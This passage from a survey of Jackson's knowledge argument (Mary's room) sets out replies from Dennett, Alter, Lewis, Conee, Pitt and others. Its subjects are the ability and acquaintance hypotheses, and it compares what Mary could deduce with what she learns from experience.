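Alter and his colleague Sven Walter saw a draft of this argument and objected that Locked RoboMary never deduces what red is like. They argued that she uses her physical knowledge to change herself, and the change gives her the new knowledge. Alter compares her to someone who learns the sum of a trapezoid's angles from a brain-altering device rather than a proof.

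Alter thinks that any other version of the story would face the same dilemma. The state the robot puts herself into either contains information about what colour experience is like or it doesn't. If it does, she got the information by entering the state, not by deducing it from physics. If it doesn't, it is hard to see how being in that state would help her find out. Alter thinks state B contains the information, even though there is nothing it is like to be in B.

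The order of the steps supports Alter. By the end of the fourth step, RoboMary has a complete description of B and of everything that B would dispose her to think and do. If what red is like followed from the physical facts, she should be able to work it out at this point, without the fifth step. But Dennett says she knows what red is like *because* she has put herself into B.

When Alter and Walter put their objection to Dennett, he replied that it relied on an "improbable and extravagant distinction" between deduction and other ways of using one's knowledge to enlighten oneself. Alter responds that if Dennett meant the distinction makes no sense, the trapezoid example shows otherwise. If Dennett meant that it has no bearing on physicalism, Alter has two answers. The first is that physicalists hold that the physical truths necessitate all the others, and arguably they do so only if the others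 can be deduced from them. Many physicalists would dispute that last step. The second answer, which is harder to resist, is that Dennett set out to refute a claim specifically about what can be deduced, so he can't say that deduction doesn't matter.

Dennett also tells a story about Rosemary, another of Mary's daughters, who has normal vision and knows as much physics as her mother. Rosemary finds it hard to imagine what it is like *not* to know what red is like. This is a limit on her imagination, but she doesn't lack any knowledge. Perhaps Dennett means that RoboMary's lock is a similar limit, which stops her imagining red but does not stop her reasoning about it. Alter replies that he said RoboMary reached her result by something more than reasoning, not that the lock interfered with her reasoning.

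Beaton (2005) also argues that Dennett's reasoning is flawed in *What RoboDennett still doesn't know*. He traces the flaw to functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by their causes and effects, rather than simply to a confusion between two senses of "know". Beaton takes the issue to be whether Dennett is right that there is "no fact of the matter" about what subjective experience consists in. According to Alter, Beaton also assumes a version of the ability hypothesis, which Alter does not.

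Beaton seems to have found the real disagreement, which is whether knowing what red is like is anything more than being disposed to think and react in certain ways. If it is nothing more, RoboMary's description of B is complete, and the fifth step gives her the dispositions but no further information. If there is something more, the description leaves it out, however detailed it is. Readers will probably decide whether RoboMary had anything left to learn based on what they already thought about functionalism, so her story is unlikely to change many minds.

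### Jackson's own denial

Jackson eventually came to deny that Mary learns anything. Dennett denies it because he thinks she has already worked out what there is to know, whereas Jackson argued in *Mind and Illusion* that there is nothing there for her to know. As Crane explains Jackson's view, the phenomenal character of an experience is wholly a matter of what the experience represents. When Mary sees a tomato, she enters a state that represents it as having a certain non-physical property, but nothing has that property. Physicalists can accept that such states exist, just as they can accept that some people believe in fairies. On this view, Mary's new experience is an illusion, so it can't give her new knowledge of the world.

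Crane replies that the argument needs only one example, which could equally be a taste, a smell or a pain. Jackson would therefore have to say that all of these are illusions too, which Crane finds barely credible for pain.

Crane also thinks that physicalists don't need to deny that Mary learns something. They can say that she gains new knowledge about things she already knew about in another way, which does not require anything non-physical. This may explain why so few physicalists have followed Dennett. However, the fact that physicalists can accept that Mary learns something doesn't show that she does.

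### Whether anyone is in a position to judge

Dennett complains that readers have no good reason to trust their sense of what Mary could not know. Alter reports that the philosopher Pete Mandik tried to support this complaint with an example from the science of vision. The visual system contains cells that respond in opposite ways to opposed colours, and these cells tire when someone stares at a colour for long enough. Paul Churchland used a model of how they tire and recover to predict that people can have afterimages in colours they would never see on the surface of an object. These "chimerical colours" include a yellow as dark as pitch black and a "hyperbolic orange" more intensely orange than any ordinary orange surface.

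Mandik imagines two people who have both seen plenty of ordinary colours. Larry knows nothing of Churchland's theory, while Hyperbolic Mary knows the theory and every other physical fact. When they first see chimerical colours, Larry will be more surprised. His experience of colours would not have told him beforehand whether there could be a yellow as dark as black. Mandik concludes that people should not rely on introspection and intuition to rule out knowing what red is like before seeing it.

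Alter is willing to accept this conclusion because it doesn't affect the non-deducibility claim. To challenge that claim, Mandik would have to show that Hyperbolic Mary could deduce from physics what chimerical colours look like, and he gives no reason to think she could. She has also seen ordinary orange and yellow, so even if she could imagine the new colours before seeing them, her case would be closer to Hume's missing shade of blue than to Mary's. Still, the example shows that people can be badly wrong about which colour experiences are possible, which is some reason to be less confident about Mary.

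Stoljar goes further with the ignorance hypothesis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he defends it mainly by comparing Mary's story with similar thought experiments. Mary knows all the physical facts, but readers of her story do not. There may be undiscovered physical facts that would let her deduce what red is like. Readers cannot take these facts into account, so their judgement that she would still be ignorant may only reflect their own ignorance.

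A chemist in 1700 might well have said that a person who knew everything about the smallest parts of water could not work out that it boils when heated. But his opinion would have been worth little, because he knew almost nothing about those parts.

Dennett says that Mary would know what red is like. Stoljar, with his ignorance hypothesis, makes the more modest claim that people today cannot rule this out. If he is right, they also have no good reason to be confident that Mary could construct her 4,765-step proof.

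Defenders of the knowledge argument can reply that they know something about all physical facts, even undiscovered ones. One suggestion, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Alter's later work, is that physical knowledge is always knowledge of structure, which can be stated fully in terms of logic, mathematics, laws of nature and perhaps space and time. If nobody can deduce the look of red from facts about structure, new physical discoveries will not help, because they will only add more facts of the same kind.

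McClelland (2019), in *The Knowledge Argument Is Either Indefensible or Redundant*, argues that defenders of the knowledge argument face a dilemma. Because of the ignorance hypothesis, they must give reasons for thinking that even a completed science would not entail the facts about experience. If they have no such reasons, nobody should accept the argument. If they do, those reasons are enough to refute physicalism without the Mary case.

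The second half of this dilemma harms defenders of Jackson less than the first, because a redundant argument can still be sound. If someone showed that structural facts can never entail facts about experience, few defenders would mind that Mary was no longer needed. But their case would then rest on a general claim about what physics can describe, which many physicalists would dispute. Jackson had turned to Mary because he wanted premises that physicalists would accept.

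In *Apropos the Knowledge Argument*, McGinn expresses a similar doubt. He agrees that familiar kinds of physical description do not entail what experience is like, but he thinks this is too easy a result, rather like pointing out that geometry does not entail it either. He knows of no proof that there couldn't be other concepts, ones nobody has now, that would connect brains with experiences. He thinks there must be descriptions of this kind, since otherwise the connection would be a miracle.

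Physicalists reassured by this have to be careful about what they count as physical. If Mary's science can include any concept that turns out to be needed to explain experience, she will know what red is like by definition, and so will a Mary in a world with non-physical qualia. Her knowledge would support physicalism only if the new concepts were recognisably physical. Jackson's argument has a related weakness, because he asks readers to judge what Mary could deduce from a completed science but cannot tell them what that science would contain.

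### What the public thinks

Philosophers who say it is obvious that Mary learns something might have been speaking only for other philosophers. In *Who knows what Mary knew?*, Gregory, Hendrickx and Turner (2022) therefore gave members of the US public a version of her story and asked whether Mary knows what it is like to see red before she has seen it. They found that 82.1 per cent thought she does not, significantly more than expected by chance, and that this view was common across demographic groups.

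The result makes it unlikely that only people trained in philosophy react to the story as Jackson did. It doesn't count against Dennett's view, however, because he had already said that many people, and probably most, think this way. He thought the story might be useful as a kind of anthropology, since it reveals what people assume about the mind. He was astonished that philosophers treated these assumptions as evidence for dualism.

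The survey also doesn't show that most people accept the non-deducibility claim. Someone who thinks Mary gains only an ability, or only an acquaintance with red, can agree that she didn't know before what seeing red was like. So can someone who thinks a better reasoner would have worked it out in the room. To test the claim, researchers would have to ask whether Mary *could* work it out. They would also need a way to tell whether the people who said no had imagined her knowing everything physical, or only a great deal.

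## The view that Mary gains abilities

According to the ability hypothesis, Mary did not know what red was like before her release, but she was not missing any facts. What she gains is the ability to imagine, remember and recognise the experience of seeing red. Similarly, someone who has read every book about bicycles may still fall off one, but this is not evidence that bicycles have non-physical properties.

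Laurence Nemirow proposed the view in a doctoral thesis in 1979, three years before Jackson introduced Mary, and repeated it in a review of a book by Nagel. David Lewis made it famous. As Stoljar notes in *Lewis on Materialism and Experience*, Lewis had been defending physicalism, which he called materialism, since his first published paper in 1966. He thought believers in qualia posed the strongest challenge to it.

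### From one ability to three

Nemirow's version of the view needs only one ability, imagining an experience. The New Atlantis quotes his remark that he understands the experience of seeing red if he can "at will visualize red". He later claimed more generally that to know what an experience is like is to know how to imagine having it, and he compared this knowledge to knowing how to wiggle one's ears.

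Lewis (1983), in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, used the example of Vegemite, a yeast-based spread. People who have never tasted it don't know what it tastes like, and they can't learn it from any amount of physics or physiology. Once they have tasted it, they can recognise the taste, imagine it, and use their imagination to predict their own behaviour, such as whether they would eat a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. Lewis (1988), in *What Experience Teaches*, listed the abilities that philosophers usually discuss: remembering, imagining and recognising the experience.

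Coleman (2009), in *Why the Ability Hypothesis is best forgotten*, rejects the view but describes these abilities well. In Coleman's example, Jill tastes wasabi for the first time, and it ruins her sushi. Afterwards she can call the taste to mind. If she later forgets the meal but can still call the taste to mind, she is imagining it rather than remembering it. She can also combine it with other tastes she knows, so she can imagine chips with wasabi and predict that she wouldn't like them. If someone sneaks wasabi into her food, she will recognise it even if she never learned its name.

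### Why Lewis thought there was no information to gain

Lewis called the view he opposed the hypothesis of phenomenal information. Its supporters think that people who taste Vegemite gain a special sort of information that no physics lesson could have given them. In Lewis's sense, people gain information when they rule out possibilities that had been open to them. For example, someone who learns that a parcel came from Leeds can rule out every other town.

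Suppose that seeing red gives Mary information in this sense. Then before her release there were at least two possibilities she could not rule out, one in which red looks to people the way it really does and one in which it looks some other way. Since she already knew every physical fact, both possibilities must match the actual world in every physical respect and differ only in what seeing red is like. If physicalism is true, there can be no such differences, and Lewis wrote that granting them "would be defeat".

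He also thought that nobody could credibly claim that science lessons would teach people what Vegemite tastes like, so he had already rejected the answer Dennett later gave. He thought the only way to answer the argument was to deny that knowing what an experience is like is a matter of having information.

So far, this reasoning only establishes what physicalists have to say. A dualist can reverse it and argue that since Mary obviously gains information, the extra possibilities exist. Lewis therefore had to show that abilities explain whatever made people believe in phenomenal information. People who have tasted Vegemite are in a state that other people are not in, tasting it is the usual way to get into that state, and lessons are no use, all of which is also true of many abilities.

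Lewis added that if there were truths of parapsychology, lessons in them would help Mary no more than lessons in physics. Phenomenal information would therefore have to be something that no lesson on any subject could convey. This is awkward for dualists, because Mary still would not learn what red looks like if her textbooks included non-physical facts.

Lewis described a machine to show how someone could have complete information and still need experience. The machine combines two devices. One is a data bank that stores what people tell it, reasons with it and answers questions. The other makes a template of any pattern it is shown and compares later patterns with the template. The machine need not be able to make templates from stored descriptions, so it may have a full description of a pattern that it cannot recognise. When someone shows it the pattern, it gains an ability but no information.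 Lewis suggested that human beings might be rather like that.

The example proves that something can lack an ability without lacking any information. It does not show that Mary is like the machine. Few people would suppose that there is anything it is like for the machine to make a template, and a defender of Jackson will say that this is why Mary's case is different.

The blog post *What the Ability Hypothesis Is Not* shows that Lewis conceded more than many of his critics notice. He agreed that when Mary sees a tomato, she learns that she is seeing colours *now*, and that she can think about "this" kind of experience and wonder whether other people have it too. He even found it plausible that she gains new concepts. But people who learn Russian presumably gain new mental representations as well, and nobody thinks there are facts that only Russian speakers can know. Lewis also allowed that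 some abilities, such as knowing how to open a combination lock, are purely a matter of information.

According to the post, a critic therefore has to show that people can have the knowledge without the abilities or the abilities without the knowledge, or else that gaining the abilities involves ruling out possible worlds. Finding a sentence that Mary can truly say she has just learned would not be enough.

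### Knowing what it is like without the abilities

Earl Conee describes a version of Mary who cannot visualise anything. While she looks attentively at a ripe tomato, she surely knows what it is like to see red, although she cannot imagine seeing it then or at any other time. If so, knowing what it is like to see red does not require the ability to imagine seeing it, which is the only ability in Nemirow's account.

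In *Imagining, Recognizing and Discriminating*, Nanay (2009) doubted that such people exist, since perceiving colours may itself require imagination. Psychologists have since studied many people who report that they cannot form visual images at will, a condition called aphantasia. These reports don't quite settle the matter, because Nanay allowed that someone might have images without being able to control them, but they make it harder to dismiss Conee's example as a fantasy.

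Pain raises a similar problem if imagining an experience means producing a faint copy of it. William Seager asks people who hold this view to see red by closing their eyes and thinking of the Canadian flag, and then to give themselves toothache by opening their mouths and thinking of their dentist. People who have had a bad toothache know what it is like, but few of them can give themselves one this way.

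The ability to remember is the easiest of Lewis's abilities to give up. Raymont (1999), in *The Know-How Response to Jackson's Knowledge Argument*, points out that someone seeing a shade of mauve for the first time has no earlier experience of it to remember. If knowing what it is like required such a memory, nobody could learn what a new experience is like by having it. In a 1995 paper, Lewis mentioned only the abilities to recognise and imagine.

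The ability to recognise red also raises a problem for Lewis's view. Nanay observes that some people who lost their sight late in life can still visualise red and say they know what it is like to see it, but can't recognise it because they can't see. A defender of Lewis could reply that they *would* recognise the experience if they had it. Nanay thinks this makes abilities far too easy to have, since even in her room Mary would have been able to recognise red if she had had the skills she has now.

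This objection seems unfair to Lewis. Whether people have the ability to recognise red depends on what they would do if they had the experience while their skills stayed the same. Someone who went blind at fifty would then recognise red, whereas Mary in her room would not know which colour she was seeing. The late-blind are therefore less of a problem for Lewis than people who cannot visualise.

Michael Tye objects that people experience far more detail than they can remember. Suppose Mary looks at a rose of a particular shade, red17. While she looks at it, she knows what it is like to see exactly that shade. But she cannot distinguish it in memory from red15 or red19, so she cannot recognise it later or imagine it precisely.

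Alter's counterexample is a patient who temporarily loses all the abilities on Lewis's list. The patient seems to know what red is like throughout, and it would be odd to say that the patient forgot it completely and then learned it again without seeing anything. Lewis could compare the patient to a pianist with a bandaged hand, who still knows how to play but cannot play at the moment. This reply works only if knowing how to do something is different from being able to do it.

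On Tye's own account, roughly, people know what an experience is like either because they are having it and know through introspection how it feels, or because they have Lewis's abilities. This account deals with both the rose and the woman who cannot visualise the tomato. However, knowing through introspection that an experience has a certain character is propositional knowledge, and Mary has this knowledge as soon as she sees red. A physicalist who accepts Tye's account therefore needs something besides abilities to explain what happens to her at that moment.

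### Martha and the missing shades

Conee also describes Martha, who is highly skilled at visualising shades that lie between shades she has seen. She has seen burgundy and fire engine red but never cherry red. Someone tells her that cherry red is midway between them. Martha can now imagine cherry red, but suppose she doesn't. Conee claims that she has the ability but does not yet know what it is like to see cherry red.

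One could reply that Martha has only the ability to *acquire* the ability. Nanay gives the example of someone who can't speak Swahili but could learn it on a course. Raymont had already answered a similar objection with the example of Sally, who wants mauve wallpaper. A sales clerk shows her two shades and tells her that a third, for which he has no sample, lies between them. Raymont agrees that a short man who can touch a basketball net only from a chair does not have the same ability as a tall man who can reach it from the floor. The short man has to climb on the chair and then reach up. But Sally has no further step to take after working out the shade between the two samples, because working it out in this way *is* imagining it. So she could imagine the shade all along.

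Raymont seems right that Sally has the ability, but it is less clear that she lacks the knowledge. Most people would say they know that elephants can't play chess, even if they have never thought about it, because they would agree at once. Perhaps Sally knows what the third shade is like in the same undemanding sense. Raymont replies that this seems plausible only because she could find out so easily. Conee and Raymont rely on a feeling that she still has something to find out, and a defender of Nemirow may not share it.

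Raymont's other decorating story is harder to assess. A brain scientist changes Ed's brain so that he can experience aquamarine, which he has never seen. Ed is good at picturing rooms with different wallpaper, and he eventually visualises aquamarine as the ideal match for his furniture. Raymont says that Ed had the ability to imagine the colour before he exercised it, but did not yet know what it was like. Readers who think that Swamp Mary knows what red is like may want to say that Ed already knew what aquamarine was like. But Swamp Mary would recognise red and could imagine it on request, whereas Ed can only come across aquamarine while searching for something else.

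In *What Imagination Teaches*, Kind (2018) quotes Lewis's claim that having an experience is "the best way or perhaps the only way" to come to know what it is like. Mary may be a counterexample. Kind argues elsewhere that Mary could already imagine red in her room. If so, she cannot gain that ability by leaving.

The natural reply is that people must imagine the experience *correctly*. Someone can imagine being a bat and get it completely wrong. The philosopher Hugh Mellor, who accepted the ability hypothesis although he was not a physicalist, proposed that people imagine an experience correctly if the way they imagine it makes them recognise it when they have it. If Mary happened to imagine red but failed to connect it with the tomato, she would not have imagined it correctly. But if her image did enable her to recognise red, Mellor would have to say that she already knew what red was like.

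### Recognising a cube by sight

Raymont argues that people can also recognise an experience without having known what it was like. He adapts a question that William Molyneux put to John Locke in the seventeenth century. Al has been blind from birth and can tell cubes from spheres by touch. If he gains his sight, can he say which is which just by looking? If he can, Raymont argues, he had the ability to recognise the visual experience of a cube before he knew what it was like to see anything.

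The evidence from people who gained sight as adults is mixed, and neither of the two men discussed here had been blind from birth. One, known as S.B., could tell the time from a wall clock after his operation because he had learned to feel the hands of a large watch. The other, Virgil, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, could recognise capital letters, which he knew by touch, but not squares and circles.

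Raymont puts more weight on an experiment by Andrew Meltzoff and Richard Borton. They gave 29-day-old infants a pacifier to suck without letting them see it. Half got a smooth, round one and half got one with small rubber nubs. When the infants then saw both kinds, they tended to look longer at the kind they had sucked. Raymont concludes that they recognised the shape by sight without having seen it before, and that at their age they can hardly have worked it out by comparing two sensations.

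People can feel shapes but not colours. Raymont accepts this but says that a defender of Jackson could use a version of the argument about seeing shapes instead. He then argues that Lewis's account fails whether knowing what an experience is like takes all three abilities or just any one of them. If it takes all three, the account fails because people can know what an experience is like without being able to remember it. If any one is enough, it fails because Sally can imagine the missing mauve, and Al can recognise a cube, without knowing what these experiences are like.

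Lewis could drop memory and require both other abilities, as his 1995 paper suggests. Raymont has an answer to this too, since Sally could recognise the missing mauve as well as imagine it. But his case against Lewis's final version then rests mostly on Sally, not the infants.

Zakeri and Ghasemi (2016), in *The Ability Hypothesis*, defend Lewis with more evidence of the same sort. They cite an experiment by Kaye and Bower, who found that 12-hour-old babies could match a pacifier in the mouth with one they saw. Kaye and Bower suggested that babies register shape in a form that doesn't belong to any one sense, and thought it unlikely that newborns form a picture of how something feels and then compare it with how it looks. Zakeri and Ghasemi infer that when Al sees a cube, he experiences a quality he already knew from touching cubes, so he did know what the experience was like before he could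 recognise it.

They support this with a version of Al who knows all of geometry and psychology but has never touched or seen a solid object. They claim he would not recognise a cube by touch or by sight.

The experiments don't show that seeing a cube feels like touching one. A common code for shape could explain how babies match the two even if the experiences are quite different. Meltzoff thought that infants looked longer at the familiar shape partly because sight gave them something new, such as its colour. To reach their conclusion, Zakeri and Ghasemi have to hold that a man blind from birth can know what it is like to see a cube, at least as regards its shape. Many people would find this harder to believe than Raymont's claims. They also accept in a note that recognition is not *necessary* for knowing what an experience is like, because of people who go blind late in life. Their defence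 therefore leaves Lewis's own version needing revision.

### Telling experiences apart

Nanay replaces recognition with discrimination. On his account, a person knows what it is like to have an experience of a certain type if and only if that person can distinguish having or imagining it from having or imagining any other experience. People can meet this condition in either of two ways, and he uses this to answer the counterexamples:

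- Conee's version of Mary cannot visualise red, but while she looks at the tomato she can tell her experience from others.
- People who go blind late in life can tell imagining red from imagining blue.
- Mary can tell red17 from red15 if someone holds a sample of red15 next to the rose. A week later she has lost this ability, but by then she no longer knows what red17 is like.
- Martha can imagine cherry red, but she can't yet tell it from a similar shade such as rubine red. Nanay says she will need "a lot of comparing and contrasting" first.

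Nanay's treatment of Martha does not fit well with his treatment of the rose. He credits Mary with the ability to discriminate red17 as soon as she sees it, before she has compared it with anything, because she *could* tell it from a sample next to it. Martha could also imagine cherry red and rubine red and notice the difference, so it is hard to see why her unused ability should not count too.

On Nanay's account, Mary learns only what it is like to see one shade of red when she sees her first rose. She learns what it is like to see red in general after she has seen many red things. Similarly, someone with an excellent palate who tastes a Sonoma Valley Pinot Noir for the first time can distinguish that sip from every other wine, but doesn't yet know what Sonoma Valley Pinot Noirs in general taste like. To know this, the taster would have to be able to distinguish any wine of that type from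 any wine of another type.

On this view, someone can know what an experience is like without knowing its name. Someone who can perfectly distinguish the imagined tastes of Vegemite and Marmite but mixes up their names still knows what both are like. By the same standard, Marianna knows what it is like to see blue even while she still thinks the sky looks like the red slide. The ability to discriminate colours therefore does not include what Mary learns about other people's experience.

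### Whether the knowledge explains the ability

Even if the knowledge and the abilities always went together, they might not be the same thing. Gertler argues that knowing what an experience is like explains the ability to imagine it, not the reverse. Ordinary speech supports her. If someone asks Mary how she picked the red tube from a box of unlabelled paints, she might answer that she knows what red looks like. If this knowledge were just her ability to pick out red things, her answer would not explain how she picked the tube.

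Lewis can explain the answer differently because he identifies the knowledge with several abilities. Mary may be able to pick out the paint partly because she can remember or imagine red. If so, her answer is informative even though it mentions only abilities.

Coleman makes a related argument using examples that supporters of the hypothesis like, such as riding a bicycle, using chopsticks and wiggling one's ears. He is willing to grant that Mary gains only abilities, but he asks why nobody can learn to ride a bicycle in a classroom. He isn't satisfied with the answer that riding is an ability and abilities need practice.

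Coleman's own answer is that beginners have to learn how balancing feels. They learn that one sensation means they are about to topple and another means they are upright, and eventually they respond without paying attention. People who use chopsticks well can tell by the feel of their fingers whether the sticks are in place. Skilled ear-wigglers started with a mirror and then learned how it feels when their ears move in circles. In each case, he argues, people gain the skill partly by learning what certain sensations are like. So the comparison with cycling can't show that Mary learns no fact. If she learns a fact when she sees red, then the cyclist also learns one, so philosophers have to settle Mary's case before the cyclist's.

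Zakeri and Ghasemi reply that the Molyneux test shows that people can have the relevant abilities without this sort of knowledge. This reply is strange, since they go on to argue that nobody can recognise an experience without already knowing what it is like.

A better reply is that the beginner has to *feel* the bicycle toppling and respond to the feeling, but the response need not come from knowing something about the feeling. Telling the sensation of toppling from the sensation of balance may itself be one of the abilities that Lewis had in mind. Coleman has shown how human beings ordinarily acquire certain skills, but he accepts, like Lewis, that magic or neurosurgery might give Jill her abilities without her ever tasting wasabi. Still, his argument weakens the bicycle as an illustration, because knowing how to ride one is no longer an obvious case of knowledge without facts.

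### If knowledge-how is knowledge of a proposition

Lewis thought that people believe in phenomenal information because they confuse two senses of "know", knowing *how* and knowing *that*. Cath points out that Lewis and Nemirow assume an idea usually credited to Gilbert Ryle, that knowing how to do something is being able to do it and involves no propositional knowledge.

In 2001 Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued that this idea is wrong. They analysed knowing how in the same way as knowing where or why. People who know how to ride a bicycle know, of some way of riding, that it is a way for them to ride. Someone who had only watched a cyclist could know this too and still be unable to ride. Stanley and Williamson therefore added that people who know how to do something must think of the way of doing it in the same practical manner as when they do it.

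If Stanley and Williamson are right, Mary's knowledge of how to imagine red is knowledge that a certain way of imagining is a way for her to imagine red. This is propositional knowledge, so Lewis can't say that she gains knowledge-how instead. Nanay tries to avoid the problem by speaking of abilities rather than knowledge-how. He admits that this may not work, because Stanley and Williamson think that being able to imagine something at least implies that one is using knowledge-how. His approach would also take away Lewis's explanation of why people say that Mary has come to *know* something.

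Cath instead accepts Stanley and Williamson's account and argues that Mary can enter a new state of knowledge without learning a new proposition. Suppose that from her neuroscience she has identified the process that would occur in her brain if she imagined red. She can think of it as "that process" and know that it is a way for her to imagine red, although she cannot make it happen. After she has seen a tomato, she can think of the same process practically, by carrying it out. She then knows how to imagine red for the first time, although the proposition she knows about the process is one she already knew.

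This restores the part of the ability hypothesis that physicalists need. Mary rules out no possibility that was open to her in the room, so she gains no information in Lewis's sense. But a physicalist who defends Lewis this way can no longer claim that Mary's new knowledge has nothing to do with propositions. She knows an old proposition in a new, practical way, and the physicalist has to explain why she could not think of it that way before she saw red.

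## The view that Mary gains acquaintance

If Mary could not think of red in a certain way until she saw it, the obvious explanation is that she had never been acquainted with it. Supporters of the acquaintance hypothesis think this explanation is almost complete, and that she learns no new fact and gains no ability by becoming acquainted with red.

### Russell's distinction

Most philosophers who write about acquaintance today take the idea from Bertrand Russell. Duncan (2021), in *Acquaintance*, explains that for Russell people are acquainted with whatever they are directly aware of, without inferring anything or relying on knowledge of truths. They know a thing *by description* when they think of it as whatever fits a certain description, such as "the King of Jordan". This relies on knowledge of truths, because nobody could think of a man as the King of Jordan without knowing something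 about what kings are.

Duncan imagines watching the actor Dwayne Johnson on television in an army green T-shirt. Duncan can describe the colour as green, but he also sees a very specific shade for which he has no concept. Russell would say that Duncan is acquainted with that shade, but not with the actor, the shirt or even the picture on the screen. Russell thought that people directly perceive only "sense data", objects that the mind produces when the world acts on it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge by Acquaintance and Knowledge by Description* adds that Russell also counted memories, universals (properties that many things can share) and probably the self as objects of acquaintance. He left out physical objects because people can doubt that they exist. Someone who seems to see an iPod may be dreaming, but can't consistently doubt having the experience.

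Russell held that acquaintance is a kind of knowledge in its own right, and that it is complete. He wrote of seeing a colour, "I know the color perfectly and completely". He could later learn truths about the colour, such as which paints have it, but he would not know the colour itself any better.

The distinction needs some changes before it fits Mary. Few philosophers still believe in sense data, so those who discuss her usually say that she becomes acquainted with a property of her own experience. Russell also thought that people could know physical objects only by description, whereas a physicalist needs Mary to know the same physical thing first by description and then by acquaintance. Gertler, in *Acquaintance, Parsimony, and Epiphenomenalism*, gives an example of a description Mary could use in her room: the phenomenal property that ordinary people experience when light with a wavelength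 of 620 to 780 nanometres strikes their retinas. If this is the property Mary becomes acquainted with when she sees a tomato, then her acquaintance doesn't require anything extra in the world. Feigl had made a similar point about his Martian. But dualists can use the distinction too, and Russell himself was a dualist.

### Conee's hypothesis

Earl Conee, who invented the Mary with no visual imagination, published his own answer to Jackson in 1994. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and Cath both describe it, and the reasoning goes roughly like this:

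1. Qualia are physical properties of experiences, and experiences are physical processes.
2. In her room, Mary can know every truth about the quality of seeing red, including which experiences have it.
3. To know something by acquaintance is to be familiar with it in the most direct way that a person can be aware of it.
4. The most direct way to apprehend a quality is to experience it.
5. So Mary cannot be acquainted with the quality of seeing red until she sees something red.
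6. When she does, she becomes acquainted with it but learns no new truth.

Conee wants to show only that someone who already believes the first step can accept Mary's story, so he does not try to prove that step. The second step is the controversial one, because Mary seems not to know the truth that people express by saying that red things look *that* way. Conee answers that she could express this truth while still in her room. She could point to someone attending to a tomato and think of "that look", meaning the look the tomato has for that person.

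To gain acquaintance in Conee's sense, Mary only has to have the experience and notice it, which she can do even if she has no visual imagination. Conee agrees that this is "an exciting discovery" for her and that she might well say "Aha!"

Pitt, in *Acquaintance and Phenomenal Concepts*, gives two examples to show how someone could discover a thing without discovering a fact. Suppose Mary knows all of geometry, but there are no icosagons (twenty-sided figures) in her room, she has never drawn one, and like everyone else she can't picture one. If she draws one, she will become acquainted with a shape she already knew all about, and nobody would conclude that having twenty sides is a non-physical property. Similarly, she may know every fact about Lake Balaton without having been to Hungary.

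However, Pitt notes that the icosagon differs from red. Mary already knows what it is to be an icosagon before she draws one, since that is just a matter of having twenty sides. But Pitt thinks that nobody can know the nature of a *phenomenal* property except by acquaintance. A physicalist should be wary of agreeing. If Mary knows every physical truth about a property and still doesn't know its nature, its nature seems not to be physical. Conee's second step would then be false.

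In *What Acquaintance Teaches*, Grzankowski and Tye offer physicalists a way to avoid this. They distinguish knowing a quality from knowing its nature, or what makes it the quality it is. Knowing its nature is propositional knowledge. Similarly, knowing what the square root of nine is takes more than acquaintance with the number three. So Mary can be as well acquainted with red as possible without learning anything about its nature, which she may already have known from her science.

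### Knowing an experience by having it

Pitt goes further than Conee. He holds that to know what an experience is like is simply to have it, though he allows that the experience may have to be attentive or last longer than a millisecond. On his view, people who taste uni (sea urchin) know what uni tastes like even if they have no idea what they are eating, and would know it even if they had no concepts at all.

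Pitt reaches this view by arguing that Mary's new knowledge can't be a new thought. Thinking, he says, is a kind of experience, as different from seeing as seeing is from smelling. People can think *about* the smell of lavender, but they can't think the smell itself, and a colour can no more be part of a thought than a smell can be part of a sound. So when Mary sees puce for the first time, she acquires no new concept of it. He believes that a person blind from birth can have the same concept of red as a sighted person. He concludes that the two must differ in what they experience rather than in what they can think.

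Tye argued in 2011 that being acquainted with an experience can't be the same as knowing what it is like. Paul may know Ann, and Ann may be the person whom Sebastian loves, but it doesn't follow that Paul knows whom Sebastian loves. Similarly, Mary may know the phenomenal character of seeing puce, and that character may be what it is like to see puce, but it doesn't follow that she knows what it is like. Pitt replies that the word "know" changes its meaning partway through these arguments. Paul is acquainted with Ann, so he is acquainted with the person Sebastian loves, even though he doesn't know *that* Sebastian loves her.

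Stoljar found this ambiguity in the phrase "knowing what it is like", and it blocks Tye's argument. But it shows only that the phrase *can* mean what Pitt says. People may mean something else when they say that Mary has learned what it is like to see red.

### Whether acquaintance is knowledge

It isn't obvious that having an experience is a way of knowing anything. A baby with a stomach ache is certainly acquainted with the pain, but perhaps the baby is just in pain and doesn't know anything as a result. This matters for Conee and Pitt because Jackson accepted from the beginning that Mary has a new kind of experience, and said this was beside the point. If acquaintance is just experience, they have told him something he had already granted.

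According to Duncan, most recent philosophers who believe in acquaintance don't count it as knowledge. They think it gives people good reasons for certain beliefs, and that those beliefs are the knowledge. Others, including Duncan, have revived Russell's view that acquaintance is itself knowledge. One argument for this view comes from Matthew Benton, who pointed out in 2017 that many languages have different words for knowing a person or thing and knowing that something is the case. Duncan doubts that this helps much, since the ordinary word for knowing a person or thing doesn't mean what Russell meant. People can truly say that they know their neighbours even at times when they aren't aware of them.

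Crane has also questioned whether there is an ordinary notion of knowledge by acquaintance. Grzankowski and Tye reply that there is one, but that its requirements depend on the object. Cities and people are complicated, so a passenger who sees London from a plane doesn't know London, and wouldn't know it after a month of sitting in Trafalgar Square. Someone who sat in silence opposite Brad Pitt for a few hours wouldn't know him either. But the taste of salt has no further parts to discover, and one whiff of a skunk is enough to know its smell.

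Even so, knowledge usually requires justification, and it is hard to say what could justify acquaintance. Grzankowski and Tye think the question is misplaced. They compare acquaintance with love. If John loves Bill, it makes no sense to ask whether his love is accurate, because loving someone does not involve representing him as being a certain way. Knowing a smell likewise can't be true or false, so the standards for knowledge of truths don't apply to it.

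That seems consistent, but it makes acquaintance much less impressive than Russell thought. If acquaintance with red is free of error only because it involves no judgment, then a headache is free of error for the same reason.

In *Renewed Acquaintance*, Gertler (2012) defends an acquaintance-based account of introspective knowledge. Duncan reports that Gertler considers some introspective judgements more secure than any judgement about the outside world. The usual reason is that nothing comes between people and their experiences that could mislead them. An actor on television may have died since the filming, and an evil demon could make someone see a table that isn't there. It is much harder to describe how someone could be similarly misled about having a headache.

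But a well-known example suggests that acquaintance isn't enough even for a simple judgement. Someone looks at a hen with forty-eight speckles and is acquainted with all of them, but has no good reason to believe there are exactly forty-eight. Mary could make a cruder mistake if someone had put the wrong label on a tin of green paint. She could look at the green, be fully acquainted with it, and falsely judge that this is what red is like.

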